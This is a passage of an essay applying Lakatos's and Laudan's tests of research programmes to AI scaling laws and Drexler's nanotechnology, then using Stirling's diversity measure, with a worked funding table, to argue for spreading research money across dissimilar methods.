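In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge a whole research programme. He called a programme progressive if it keeps predicting new facts and some of the predictions turn out to be true, and degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to explain what has already happened. His favourite example of a progressive programme was Newtonian physics, which Edmond Halley used to predict the return of a comet. The comet reappeared on Christmas Day 1758, after Halley had died.

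Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that a programme should be judged by the number and importance of the problems it solves, minus the difficulties it leaves or creates. A programme can make progress in this sense without making surprising predictions. Expert systems did well on Laudan's test when they helped companies diagnose faulty equipment, but poorly on Lakatos's, because nobody learned anything unexpected about intelligence from them.

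The scaling laws for language models do well on both measures. Before anyone had trained a larger model, researchers predicted how much its errors would fall, and the resulting models solved many practical problems. Drexler's programme has a more mixed record. He made detailed predictions about what positioned molecules would do, which Lakatos would have welcomed, but experimenters have confirmed very few of them. If supporters respond to each missed date only with a new explanation of the delay, Lakatos would call the programme degenerating.

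Neither test sets a deadline for giving up on a programme. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme could recover, as neural networks did after decades of neglect. Paul Feyerabend objected that if it is reasonable to wait a while, it may be reasonable to wait a little longer. Laudan's test also depends on how problems are counted, and speech recognition could be one problem or a hundred. But he usefully distinguished accepting a programme's claims from pursuing it. A young programme that is solving problems quickly may be worth funding even if an older one has solved more.

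A programme can be progressive by either test without getting any closer to an outsider's goal. DNA nanotechnology has produced correct predictions and solved many problems, which is evidence that the field is healthy but not that it will lead to an assembler.

### How different are the aims?

If research programmes have unrelated aims, it also helps to know how varied they are. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, broke diversity into three parts in 2007. Variety is the number of kinds, balance is how evenly people divide their effort between them, and disparity is how different the kinds are. In the simplest version of his measure, each pair of kinds contributes

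d × p₁ × p₂,

where d is the difference between the two, from 0 to 1, and p₁ and p₂ are their shares of the total effort. Adding up all the pairs gives the diversity.

Suppose a funder can support transformers, Mamba-like networks and logic programming. Transformers and Mamba-like networks are fairly similar, so the difference between them might be 0.2. Logic programming is very different from both, so its difference from each might be 0.9.

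| Transformers | Mamba-like networks | Logic programming | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.08 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.23 |

A small amount of money for logic programming adds more diversity than an even split between two similar networks. The funder with three methods also has less diversity than the one who splits the money evenly between transformers and logic programming, because most of the three-way budget goes to similar networks. These results depend on the difference assigned to each pair of methods, which is a matter of judgement. An engineer might put Mamba and the transformer much further apart than 0.2. Stirling's general formula lets users adjust how much disparity and balance count, but they have to defend that choice as well.

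It makes sense to fund several methods when nobody knows which will work and they are likely to fail for different reasons. Suppose a budget could give one method a 45% chance of success, or five unrelated methods a 20% chance each. Spreading the money gives a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. Five versions of the same method might all fail together, so funding them would provide little protection against failure.

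A range of aims is also valuable if people want different things. Patients want better drugs, engineers want stronger materials, and chemists may just want to know why a reaction works. A funder who moved all their money to the assembler would get more research on that goal and less on what other people want. Funders should judge each programme by its own aim and keep the results separate, since a cure for one disease doesn't make up for a failed search for a better battery.

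Spreading money too thinly can be just as wasteful, because some projects need a minimum amount to have any chance. If it takes $2 million to prepare a clean diamond surface and maintain a microscope's tip, 20 groups with $100,000 each may all fail before placing a single atom.
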